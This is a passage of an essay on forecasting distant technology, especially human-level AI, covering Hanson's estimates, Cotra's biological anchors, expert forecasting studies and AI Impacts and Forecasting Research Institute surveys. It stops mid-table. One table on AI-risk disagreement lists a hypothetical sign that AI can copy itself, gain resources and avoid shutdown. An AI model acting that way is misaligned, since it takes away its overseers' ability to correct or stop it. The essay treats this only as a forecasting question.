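Projecting when a machine could do any intellectual work requires some measure of how far AI has come. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson used the judgement of longtime researchers. He had been an AI researcher around 1990 and returned to an AI conference two decades later. He guessed that his own area had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

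If AI research covers 10 percent of the distance to human level in 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years at that rate, or 400 if it covers only 5 percent. In his post, Hanson said only that at current rates there was probably at least a century to go, and "maybe a great many centuries". In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he estimated that half the subfields of AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable machine would probably take longer.

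Nobody can measure "distance to human level". Over the next five years, Hanson put the same question to more specialists. Claire Cardie said work on natural language had come 20 percent of the way in 20 years, while Thore Husfeldt said work on explanations people can understand had come less than 0.5 percent. At constant rates, reaching human level would take 100 years in total by Cardie's estimate and more than 4,000 by Husfeldt's. Two specialists in constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules) said machines had reached human level in their field 20 years earlier.

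The estimate also depends heavily on who is surveyed. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same calculation to two sets of answers. Hanson's informal survey gave 372 years, and a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers gave 36. Two-thirds of respondents to the larger survey said progress was accelerating, which undermines any calculation that assumes a constant rate.

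At Hanson's rate, AI should have covered another 4 to 7 percent of the distance between 2012 and 2026. In that time it went from writing one-sentence summaries of short videos, of which judges rated about a quarter as true, to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has yet built a machine that can do all intellectual work, so the predicted date could still turn out right, but progress has clearly not stayed at the constant rate he assumed. Hanson did qualify his estimate with "at current rates of progress", and some of his later respondents noticed the change coming. In 2016, for example, Henry Kautz told him that work on language had sped up noticeably over the previous five years.

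### Pricing the expensive route

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, she estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much computation.

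Nobody knew the threshold, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. These are the figures in Epoch AI's summary:

| Guess | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one human brain does by the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| The same, with feedback within days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after months or years | 10^37 | 20% |
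| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

"Feedback" here means the time it takes to find out whether a change to the network made it better or worse. For the second part of the question, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Cotra also assumed that spending on one system would stop growing at 1 percent of the largest national economy. These assumptions gave about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

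The evolution figure matters most for an upper bound. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of intelligence, so people who could afford to repeat all of that computation would have at least one way to get the same result. Any method that needed less computation would get them there sooner. Epoch AI accordingly describes the date for training one huge model as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI. Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, adds that at Cotra's rates even the most extreme amounts of computation will probably become affordable this century.

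Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations. Reaching 10^41 by 2526 would require average growth of only 8.5 percent a year, counting better algorithms as extra computation. But this growth has ceilings too. Cotra's limit on spending is 1 percent of the American economy, now around $300 billion, which is about 65,000 times the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost. Combined with a millionfold fall in the price of computation, that much spending gives about 6 × 10^33 operations. Better algorithms and a larger economy would have to supply the remaining factor of about 15 million. Algorithms alone would take 48 to 72 years to do so if they halved the computation needed every two to three years, assuming they can improve that much.

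Even then, the computation might not be enough, because the estimate covers only the activity of nervous systems. A rerun of evolution would also need some substitute for the environment, including predators, weather and food.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, objected in 2021 to the whole approach. He argued that machines and evolution use computation so differently that the amount one needed can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. The amount of computation AI needs depends on how much researchers know about building it, and nobody can plot that knowledge on a chart. Since knowledge mostly accumulates, he expected researchers to find a method that needs less computation before the more demanding one became affordable, so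 dates based on the more demanding one would tend to be too late.

This is a serious objection to using 2052 as a best guess. It weakens an upper bound much less, because an upper bound only has to be late enough. If Yudkowsky is right that the estimated requirements are too high, the bound is more likely to hold.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checked Cotra's inputs against five years of data. Her estimates were close for spending and the price of computation, but far too low for algorithmic progress. Algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year, compared with the 30 percent she had assumed, mainly from one study of image recognition. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of her model. As a result, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, which over five years compounds to a factor of about 140,000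 instead of about 600. Putting the corrected rates into Davidson's later model of the same kind (2023) moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

The guesses about the threshold mattered less. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the predicted date by only about five years. For a quantity that grows by 2 percent a year, the same error moves the date by 349 years. This is a large part of why trends are more useful for predicting thinking machines than starships, at least while computation keeps growing this fast.

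People still disagree about whether the method deserves credit. Astral Codex Ten points out that the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared, and that progress has mostly come from more computation, as Cotra assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part is estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong. Nobody can say how much computation AGI needs until somebody builds it, so the second argument can't be settled yet.

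Cotra's more recent forecasts have also been too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written less than two months later, she reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. She now expected more than 100 hours by December and, for the first time, saw no solid trend showing that the full automation of AI research wasn't coming soon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster also brought forward his median date, from late 2029 to mid-2028, for AI that an AI company would value above all its human programmers.

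Hanson and Cotra both expected AI to arrive later than now seems likely, which doesn't undermine a claim of "within 500 years". But both errors arose because a rate changed, and rates can also fall. The recent growth in computation depends on spending that has multiplied many times over and can't keep doing so indefinitely. If AGI needs far more computation than the next decade of growth can supply, progress after that could be very slow.

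### Agencies that have to look centuries ahead

Some government bodies have to make assumptions about the distant future even if nobody can forecast it. The US Social Security Administration projects the economy 75 years ahead and publishes low-cost, intermediate and high-cost scenarios. An earlier version of *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compared these scenarios with ranges from the best statistical models. The ranges were very similar for growth in income and productivity, but the models gave wider ranges for inflation and long-term interest rates, which suggests that the official scenarios leave out some plausible futures.

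The social cost of carbon is an estimate in dollars of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Because the gas stays in the air for centuries, US agencies have calculated the harm up to the year 2300, which requires estimating the size of the future economy. In 2010, a group of agencies extended published scenarios that ended in 2100 by assuming that growth in income per person would decline in a straight line to zero in 2300, and that population growth would reach zero in 2200.

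If income per person is growing by 2 percent a year in 2100 and growth slows steadily to zero by 2300, income multiplies by about seven over those two centuries, compared with 52 if growth never slows. But nobody had evidence that growth would stop in 2300 in particular. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency switched to thousands of scenarios from the research institute Resources for the Future, which combined a statistical model of growth with the judgement of economists. A range of scenarios represents the uncertainty better than a single projection does, but these scenarios still describe total income and emissions, not which machines people will have in 2300.

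The rules for burying nuclear waste cover much longer periods and avoid forecasting technology. For the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on radiation doses for a million years. The Department of Energy has to consider how the geology, groundwater and climate might change in that time, but it must assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology stay as they are at the time of its licence application.

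The rules for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a working repository in New Mexico, are similar but cover 10,000 years. The Department of Energy has to estimate how often people looking for oil or gas might drill into the waste. It uses the rate of deep drilling in the region over the previous 100 years and assumes that drilling methods won't change.

Regulators assume that people will drill for oil in the same way in the year 12,000, though nobody involved believes it. The assumption lets them ask whether a repository's rock would protect people like us, which geologists can study, without first settling what people will be like. The result is a forecast conditional on that assumption. This works for a repository because the rock provides most of the protection whatever people invent. A forecaster asked whether a starship will arrive by 2526 can't hold technology constant, because the change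 in technology is what they have to predict.

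## What expert judgement adds

When neither a historical record nor a trend settles a question, people usually turn to specialists. An engineer or a diplomat may know which obstacles are serious and who is working on them, information that a count of past failures leaves out. It's hard to tell whether this knowledge makes long-range forecasts more accurate, because hardly anyone has collected experts' forecasts and waited decades to check them.

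### Bombs and borders, 25 years on

Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

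Tetlock and colleagues could not score the last of these forecasts until 2022. They classed four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in the 1997 group as experts on borders. The table gives their Brier scores. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All |
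|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Proliferation, non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Proliferation, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Borders, non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The "base rate" rows are for an imaginary forecaster who gives every candidate the same probability, equal to how often the event happened. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, so it's a demanding standard. Proliferation experts clearly beat this forecaster over 10 and 25 years.

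The experts also beat the non-experts. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72 percent and the non-experts 52 percent. For countries that did not, the experts had given 9 percent and the non-experts 13 percent. When the experts put a country above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts, so they weren't just raising more alarms.

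Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. The experts' overall score was slightly worse than the non-experts', but the gap was well within what chance would produce. As the forecast horizon lengthened, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

Tetlock chose topics that would give forecasters a chance, looking for things that change slowly, but not so slowly that "no change" is always the right answer. This ruled out questions that were too hard, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

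The study provides almost no evidence about near-certainty, because participants had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points. Someone who was 99 percent sure had to choose between 90 and 100. The problem was worse at the low end of the scale, because most of these events were unlikely. Tetlock told participants to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10 percent, and 65 percent of answers were zero.

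### Skill or a lucky topic?

Sceptics about long-range political forecasting think that small accidents soon change the course of history unpredictably. They can point out that expertise didn't help on borders, which made up more than half of the questions, and that all the successful predictions of new nuclear powers concerned just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Perhaps the proliferation experts' general views happened to suit a fairly calm 25 years and would have failed in a different period.

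Optimists can reply that the experts kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had been a nuclear power from 2008, and even as if there had been an arms race across the Middle East. The lead also held when the comparison covered only the three countries that went nuclear, so it did not come only from easy cases such as Sweden. Optimists explain the difference between the nuclear and border results by arguing that the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics that moves a border.

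Tetlock and colleagues say it would be unwise to draw sweeping conclusions from so little data. They propose that sceptics and optimists about expertise design the next study together and state beforehand what they expect. In their example, which uses a standard measure of the size of a difference, sceptics would expect expertise to have an effect of 0 beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and optimists would expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. The proliferation result was 0.4, four standard deviations from the sceptics' figure and 1.3 from the optimists'. The result on borders, a difference of 0.08 in favour of the non-experts, is closer to what the sceptics would expect.

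The optimists have the stronger argument on nuclear proliferation, but it only weakly supports long-range technology forecasts. The experts were predicting which governments would build nuclear weapons, which had existed since 1945, so none of them had to foresee an invention. Similarly, it might make sense to ask specialists which governments would pay for a starship once someone had a working design, but whether anyone will come up with that design is a different kind of question.

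The scores also don't show how accurate such experts would be over 500 years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. On that curve, proliferation experts would still beat a 50–50 guess after a century, while forecasts about borders would become no better than guessing soon after 50 years. A curve of the same shape through the proliferation experts' scores at 5 and 25 years reaches about 0.23 at 500 years, almost as bad as guessing. But those two scores are rounded, and the unrounded scores could give a result anywhere from 0.13 to 0.41.

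### Stretching a probability over a century

People tend to raise their probabilities too little as the period gets longer. If an event has a 1 percent chance each year and the years are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of happening within a century, not the 100 percent that comes from adding up the yearly chances. Someone who thinks of the 1 percent as fixed, whatever the period, may give the century 1 percent too.

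Tetlock and colleagues tested how people extended their forecasts to longer periods by calculating what each person's five-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years, then comparing the results with the person's answers. Suppose someone gave a 20 percent chance over five years, 50 percent over 10 and 80 percent over 25. If the risk stays constant, 20 percent over five years compounds to 36 percent over 10 and 67 percent over 25. The person's answers differ from these figures by 14 and 13 points, an average of 13.5. Simple addition would give 40 and 100 percent, for an average difference of 15 points.

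Compounding fitted the forecasts slightly better than addition did, with an average gap of 8 percentage points across all forecasts, compared with 10 for addition. Most people who started at 10 percent or higher gave lower probabilities for longer periods than compounding implies. The proliferation experts' forecasts came closest to compounding.

Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely cause is anchoring, meaning that people find it hard to move far enough from their first number. They also consider whether the risk really changed over time, but doubt that it did between 1997 and 2022.

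A third possibility is that some of the forecasters' apparent insensitivity to the horizon may be reasonable doubt about the rate. Compounding assumes that the forecaster knows the rate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a country has no interest in a bomb and that it has a 40 percent chance of getting one in every five-year period. The overall chance is 20 percent for the first five years, but only 46 percent for 25 years, compared with 67 percent if the 20 percent were compounded, because there is a 50 percent chance that the country will never try. The probability given by Laplace's rule rises more slowly than it would at a constant rate for the same reason.

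The longest-range forecasts in the study concerned nuclear war. In 1997, participants estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares their average answers with what their 10-year figures would imply if the yearly risk stayed constant.

| Years ahead | Experts' answer | Experts' 10-year figure, compounded | Non-experts' answer | Non-experts' 10-year figure, compounded |
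|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' figure for a century is exactly what their figure for a decade implies. The non-experts' figure for a decade was much higher, but it rose little by comparison over a century. Averaging across each group exaggerates this inconsistency a little. If 13 people in a hundred were certain of a nuclear war within ten years and the rest thought it impossible, the average would stay at 13 percent over any longer period without anyone having made a mistake. The non-experts did disagree widely, so averaging may partly explain why their figure rose so little.

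The proliferation experts did better than the non-experts on the questions that have since been settled, but the two groups' forecasts for 2097 were nearly the same, at about 40 percent, so the experts' better record does not help in choosing between them. Their record on nuclear war also depends on the one course that history happened to take. If a war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the non-experts, 0.85 against 0.73, because they had been more confident that there wouldn't be one.

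When people are insensitive to the horizon, their estimate for a 500-year claim can depend on which period they consider first. A person who starts with the coming century might give the starship a 5 percent chance, which compounds to 23 percent by 2526. The same person, asked first about 2526, might say 90 percent and then feel that the chance within a century should be at least 50 percent. These estimates are inconsistent, but the inconsistency doesn't show which of them to change.

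### Two names for nearly the same machine

The wording of a question can matter even more than its horizon. AI Impacts has used two descriptions of machines that outperform people at work in its surveys of AI researchers. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

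In the latest survey, from 2023, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median for full automation was more than 69 years later, in the next century.

Full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the survey's forecasts put it later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, it should be possible to build machines for every occupation. The survey put the two questions to different people, so the researchers contradicted themselves only as a group. Perhaps people thought of nurses and plumbers when asked about occupations, but of things a computer already does when asked about tasks.

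Two wordings that describe almost the same thing produced forecasts far enough apart to change whether a 500-year claim is nearly certain. The first gave even odds by 2047, 24 years after the survey. If the rate were constant, the chance of success within 500 years would be over 99.99 percent. The second gave even odds by 2116, 93 years after the survey. On the same assumption, the chance within 500 years would be about 98 percent, which is too low to justify near-certainty.

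A much-discussed change in expert forecasts hardly affects predictions over 500 years. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, both dates imply a probability of more than 99.9 percent within 500 years.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach a given level, such as 50 percent, and others for the chance by a given year. For someone with a settled view, both forms should produce the same curve of probability over time. When a change of form or wording moves the answer by decades, respondents are probably working out their view on the spot, and the result shouldn't be read as a measurement of what experts already know.

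### What a tournament found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about human extinction by 2100.

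By September 2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3 percent and specialists at 8.6 percent.

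Forecasters can also overestimate technological progress, as they did by a wide margin for climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

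Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

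The tournament also compared people's short-range accuracy with their views on the long-range risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had all thought that extinction by 2100 was unlikely, that would have been some reason to agree with them.

The best short-range forecasters disagree with one another about long-range questions as much as everybody else does, so nobody can defend a long-range forecast by saying that those forecasters agree with it. Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions. The tournament couldn't test this because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so it could only compare people's short-range accuracy with their opinions.

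Discussion didn't help much either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side appreciably changed the other's views. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence on their own side when the result is less likely to embarrass them. Forecasters face no such risk with a claim about 2526, because they won't live to see the result.

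Some groups have forecast AI progress well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts of self-selected survey respondents were mostly about right for tests related to AI research. Half of the same respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their accuracy is a reason to listen to them about next year's tests but, given the tournament's results, a much weaker reason to accept their date for machines that outdo people at everything.

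### The prize problems

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe its first results, from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

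The median expert gave a 20 percent chance by the end of 2030 and 60 percent by the end of 2040. The experts disagreed a great deal about 2040, with a quarter putting the chance at 81 percent or higher and another quarter at 30 percent or lower.

AI solved two of the problems in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that an internal system produced the proof. In November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

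Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the result. Two other programs confirmed that the theorem the code proves is the Riemann hypothesis.

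A single success can't show that 60 percent was wrong, because a 60 percent forecast already makes success more likely than not. The timing was more surprising. A 20 percent chance by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the years from mid-2025, gives about a 5 percent chance of a solution by September 2026. The result also favours the optimistic quarter of the panel over the pessimistic quarter by a ratio of at least 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1.

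However, the panel's question differs from "will AI solve one of these problems?" because it requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that somebody has found a solution. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helped write the panel's paper, looked up the institute's rules before making his forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. He therefore gave only a 2 percent chance of such reports by the end of 2027.

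On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will probably resolve as "no", even though AI had solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 question could also resolve as "no" despite a solution. When Grigori Perelman solved the Poincaré conjecture, the institute took seven years to announce that he had met its conditions. If it takes as long with the Riemann hypothesis, the announcement will come in 2033 at the earliest. Some of the experts who said 20 percent for 2030 may have expected a solution but doubted that the institute would announce it in time. If they all allowed for the two-year wait, the implied chance of a solution by September 2026 rises from about 5 to 7 percent, which is still low.

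Mayland himself gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. He said the biggest influence on these estimates was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. About 20 months later, a rival's AI system solved one. Mayland reckoned that the problems were about 100 years old on average and that people had solved one, a history that would have suggested lower probabilities.

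So inside knowledge was more useful than the base rate here. But it's hard to turn this into a rule, because company leaders make many predictions. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Mayland had to judge which insider to believe, and he could easily have picked another.

### Dates for broader ability

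The panel returned to the longer-range question in the spring of 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a system on sale that can outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This definition is a little narrower than a machine that can do any intellectual work.

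According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

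The date of 2050 applies only if the system arrives this century, which the experts give an 80 percent chance. The overall chance of having it by 2050 is therefore roughly half of that, or 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

These dates may well be too late. In the same survey, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, in May, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. Two of the mathematics problems have been solved since then. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* disputes the wording of one of the panel's earlier questions, but that question was about progress by 2030.

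The panel gives an 80 percent chance that the machine will arrive by 2100. For the claim "within 500 years", the experts' views on the remaining 20 percent matter much more than whether their median is 2035 or 2050. To be 99 percent sure of arrival by 2526, someone who accepts the panel's figure can leave only one of those 20 percentage points for failure. They would have to be 95 percent confident that, if the machine hasn't arrived by 2100, it will arrive in the next 426 years. At a constant rate, that means about a 50 percent chance in each century after 2100, provided it hasn't already arrived.

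That assumption might be reasonable, but it doesn't come from the panel's answers. If such a machine still didn't exist in 2100, after 75 more years of effort, something would have gone badly wrong with the research, with civilisation or with people's willingness to build it, and the same obstacle might well remain in 2200. The experts were not asked how likely that is, and it can't be inferred from their dates for this century.

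## Testing a claim before its deadline

A sceptic can ask anyone who says "within 500 years" what they expect to see by 2036. If the answer is "nothing in particular", no event before then can count for or against the claim. Someone who names an event should also say how likely it is, and how much their confidence in the claim would change if it happened and if it didn't.

Those numbers have to fit together. Call the claimant's present probability p, the chance that the sign appears y, the estimate if it appears a, and the estimate if it doesn't b. Then

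p = y × a + (1 − y) × b

Suppose someone gives the starship a 60 percent chance by 2526 and names a full-size test of an engine powerful enough for the voyage as a sign. They think there is a 5 percent chance of such a test by 2036, and a test would raise their estimate to 80 percent. Then b, their estimate if there is no test by 2036, must be (0.60 − 0.05 × 0.80)/0.95, or about 59 percent. Ten years without a test would lower their estimate by about one percentage point.

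A useful early sign is much harder to find when the claimant is 99 percent sure, because good news can raise the estimate by at most one percentage point. The estimates after good and bad news, weighted by how likely the claimant thinks each is, must average 99 percent, so bad news can lower the estimate much only if the claimant thinks it is very unlikely.

| Chance the claimant gives the sign | Lowest the 99% can fall if the sign doesn't appear |
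|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 98% | 50% |

A near-certain prediction can be seriously tested within ten years only if the claimant names something they are almost sure will happen by then. People who work on AI might be able to name such an event, but it's hard to think of any step towards a starship that a sensible person would call 98 percent likely by 2036.

### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

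In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an attempt to find such signs. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all specialists, while the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and by video, and proposed events whose outcome would be known by 2030 and would change somebody's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

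Both groups' estimates hardly changed. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Outside events contributed to the worried group's fall, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

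The table gives median answers for some of the proposed signs. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not average out as the formula requires.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried / sceptical) | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
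| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 19% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

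For each group, the most informative event was a change of mind among people they already trusted. Learning from such a change is sensible, but it leaves open what evidence those people would need.

The sign in the top row reduced the disagreement between the two sides the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2 percent, and a worried participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9 percent. Yael gave the sign a 31.5 percent chance of appearing. If testers found those abilities, Yael's estimate of the risk would rise to 30.5 percent, and if they didn't, it would fall to 19.4 percent. The weighted average, 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4, equals Yael's original 22.9 percent. Blake would stay close to 0.2 percent either way.

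So the gap between Blake and Yael, now 22.7 points, would widen to about 30 if the sign appeared and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. If we weight the two outcomes by a probability between Blake's and Yael's, the expected gap is between 21 and 22 points, so checking for the best sign they had would close about 5 percent of the disagreement on average.

Some of this was inevitable, because a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent. Better signs may also exist that nobody thought of. But something close to one of the proposed events has since happened. In 2023 both groups thought it unlikely that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and in 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. By the groups' own figures, this should leave the sceptics' estimate about the same and make the worried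 group slightly less worried, so even a very surprising result does little to settle their disagreement.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. The sceptics put the chance of AI doing humanity some form of severe harm over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. They differed mostly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force deciding what happens was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

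If one person expects a technology in 2450 and another expects it never to arrive, events before 2030 can do little to show who is right. This seriously limits early indicators for 500-year claims, which are often compatible with any near future. The definition of the catastrophe had a similar problem. A collapse counted only if it lasted a million years, so a question about 2100 might not be settled until long after that date.

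Opponents do sometimes learn from each other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and the rest said it was complicated. However, those scholars could usually run an experiment, whereas the 22 forecasters could only talk.

### Paying people to predict each other

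Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to grade forecasts without waiting for any event, even an early indicator. The organiser puts people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question honestly, each person's best guess at that median is also their best guess at the truth.

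Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers does not guarantee that they will work hard. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all work hard and say 500 million, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say zero without doing any work. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. The low-effort outcomes are ruled out if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the game always works hard, provided that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same number.

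Karger and colleagues tested the idea on ten questions that did have answers. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast things like the weather, oil prices and covid cases on 30 June. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another competed for prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third had prizes drawn at random. The table shows the median error, measured in standard deviations from the random-prize group's average, so lower is better. (A few huge errors pull that average up, which is why every median is negative.)

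| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
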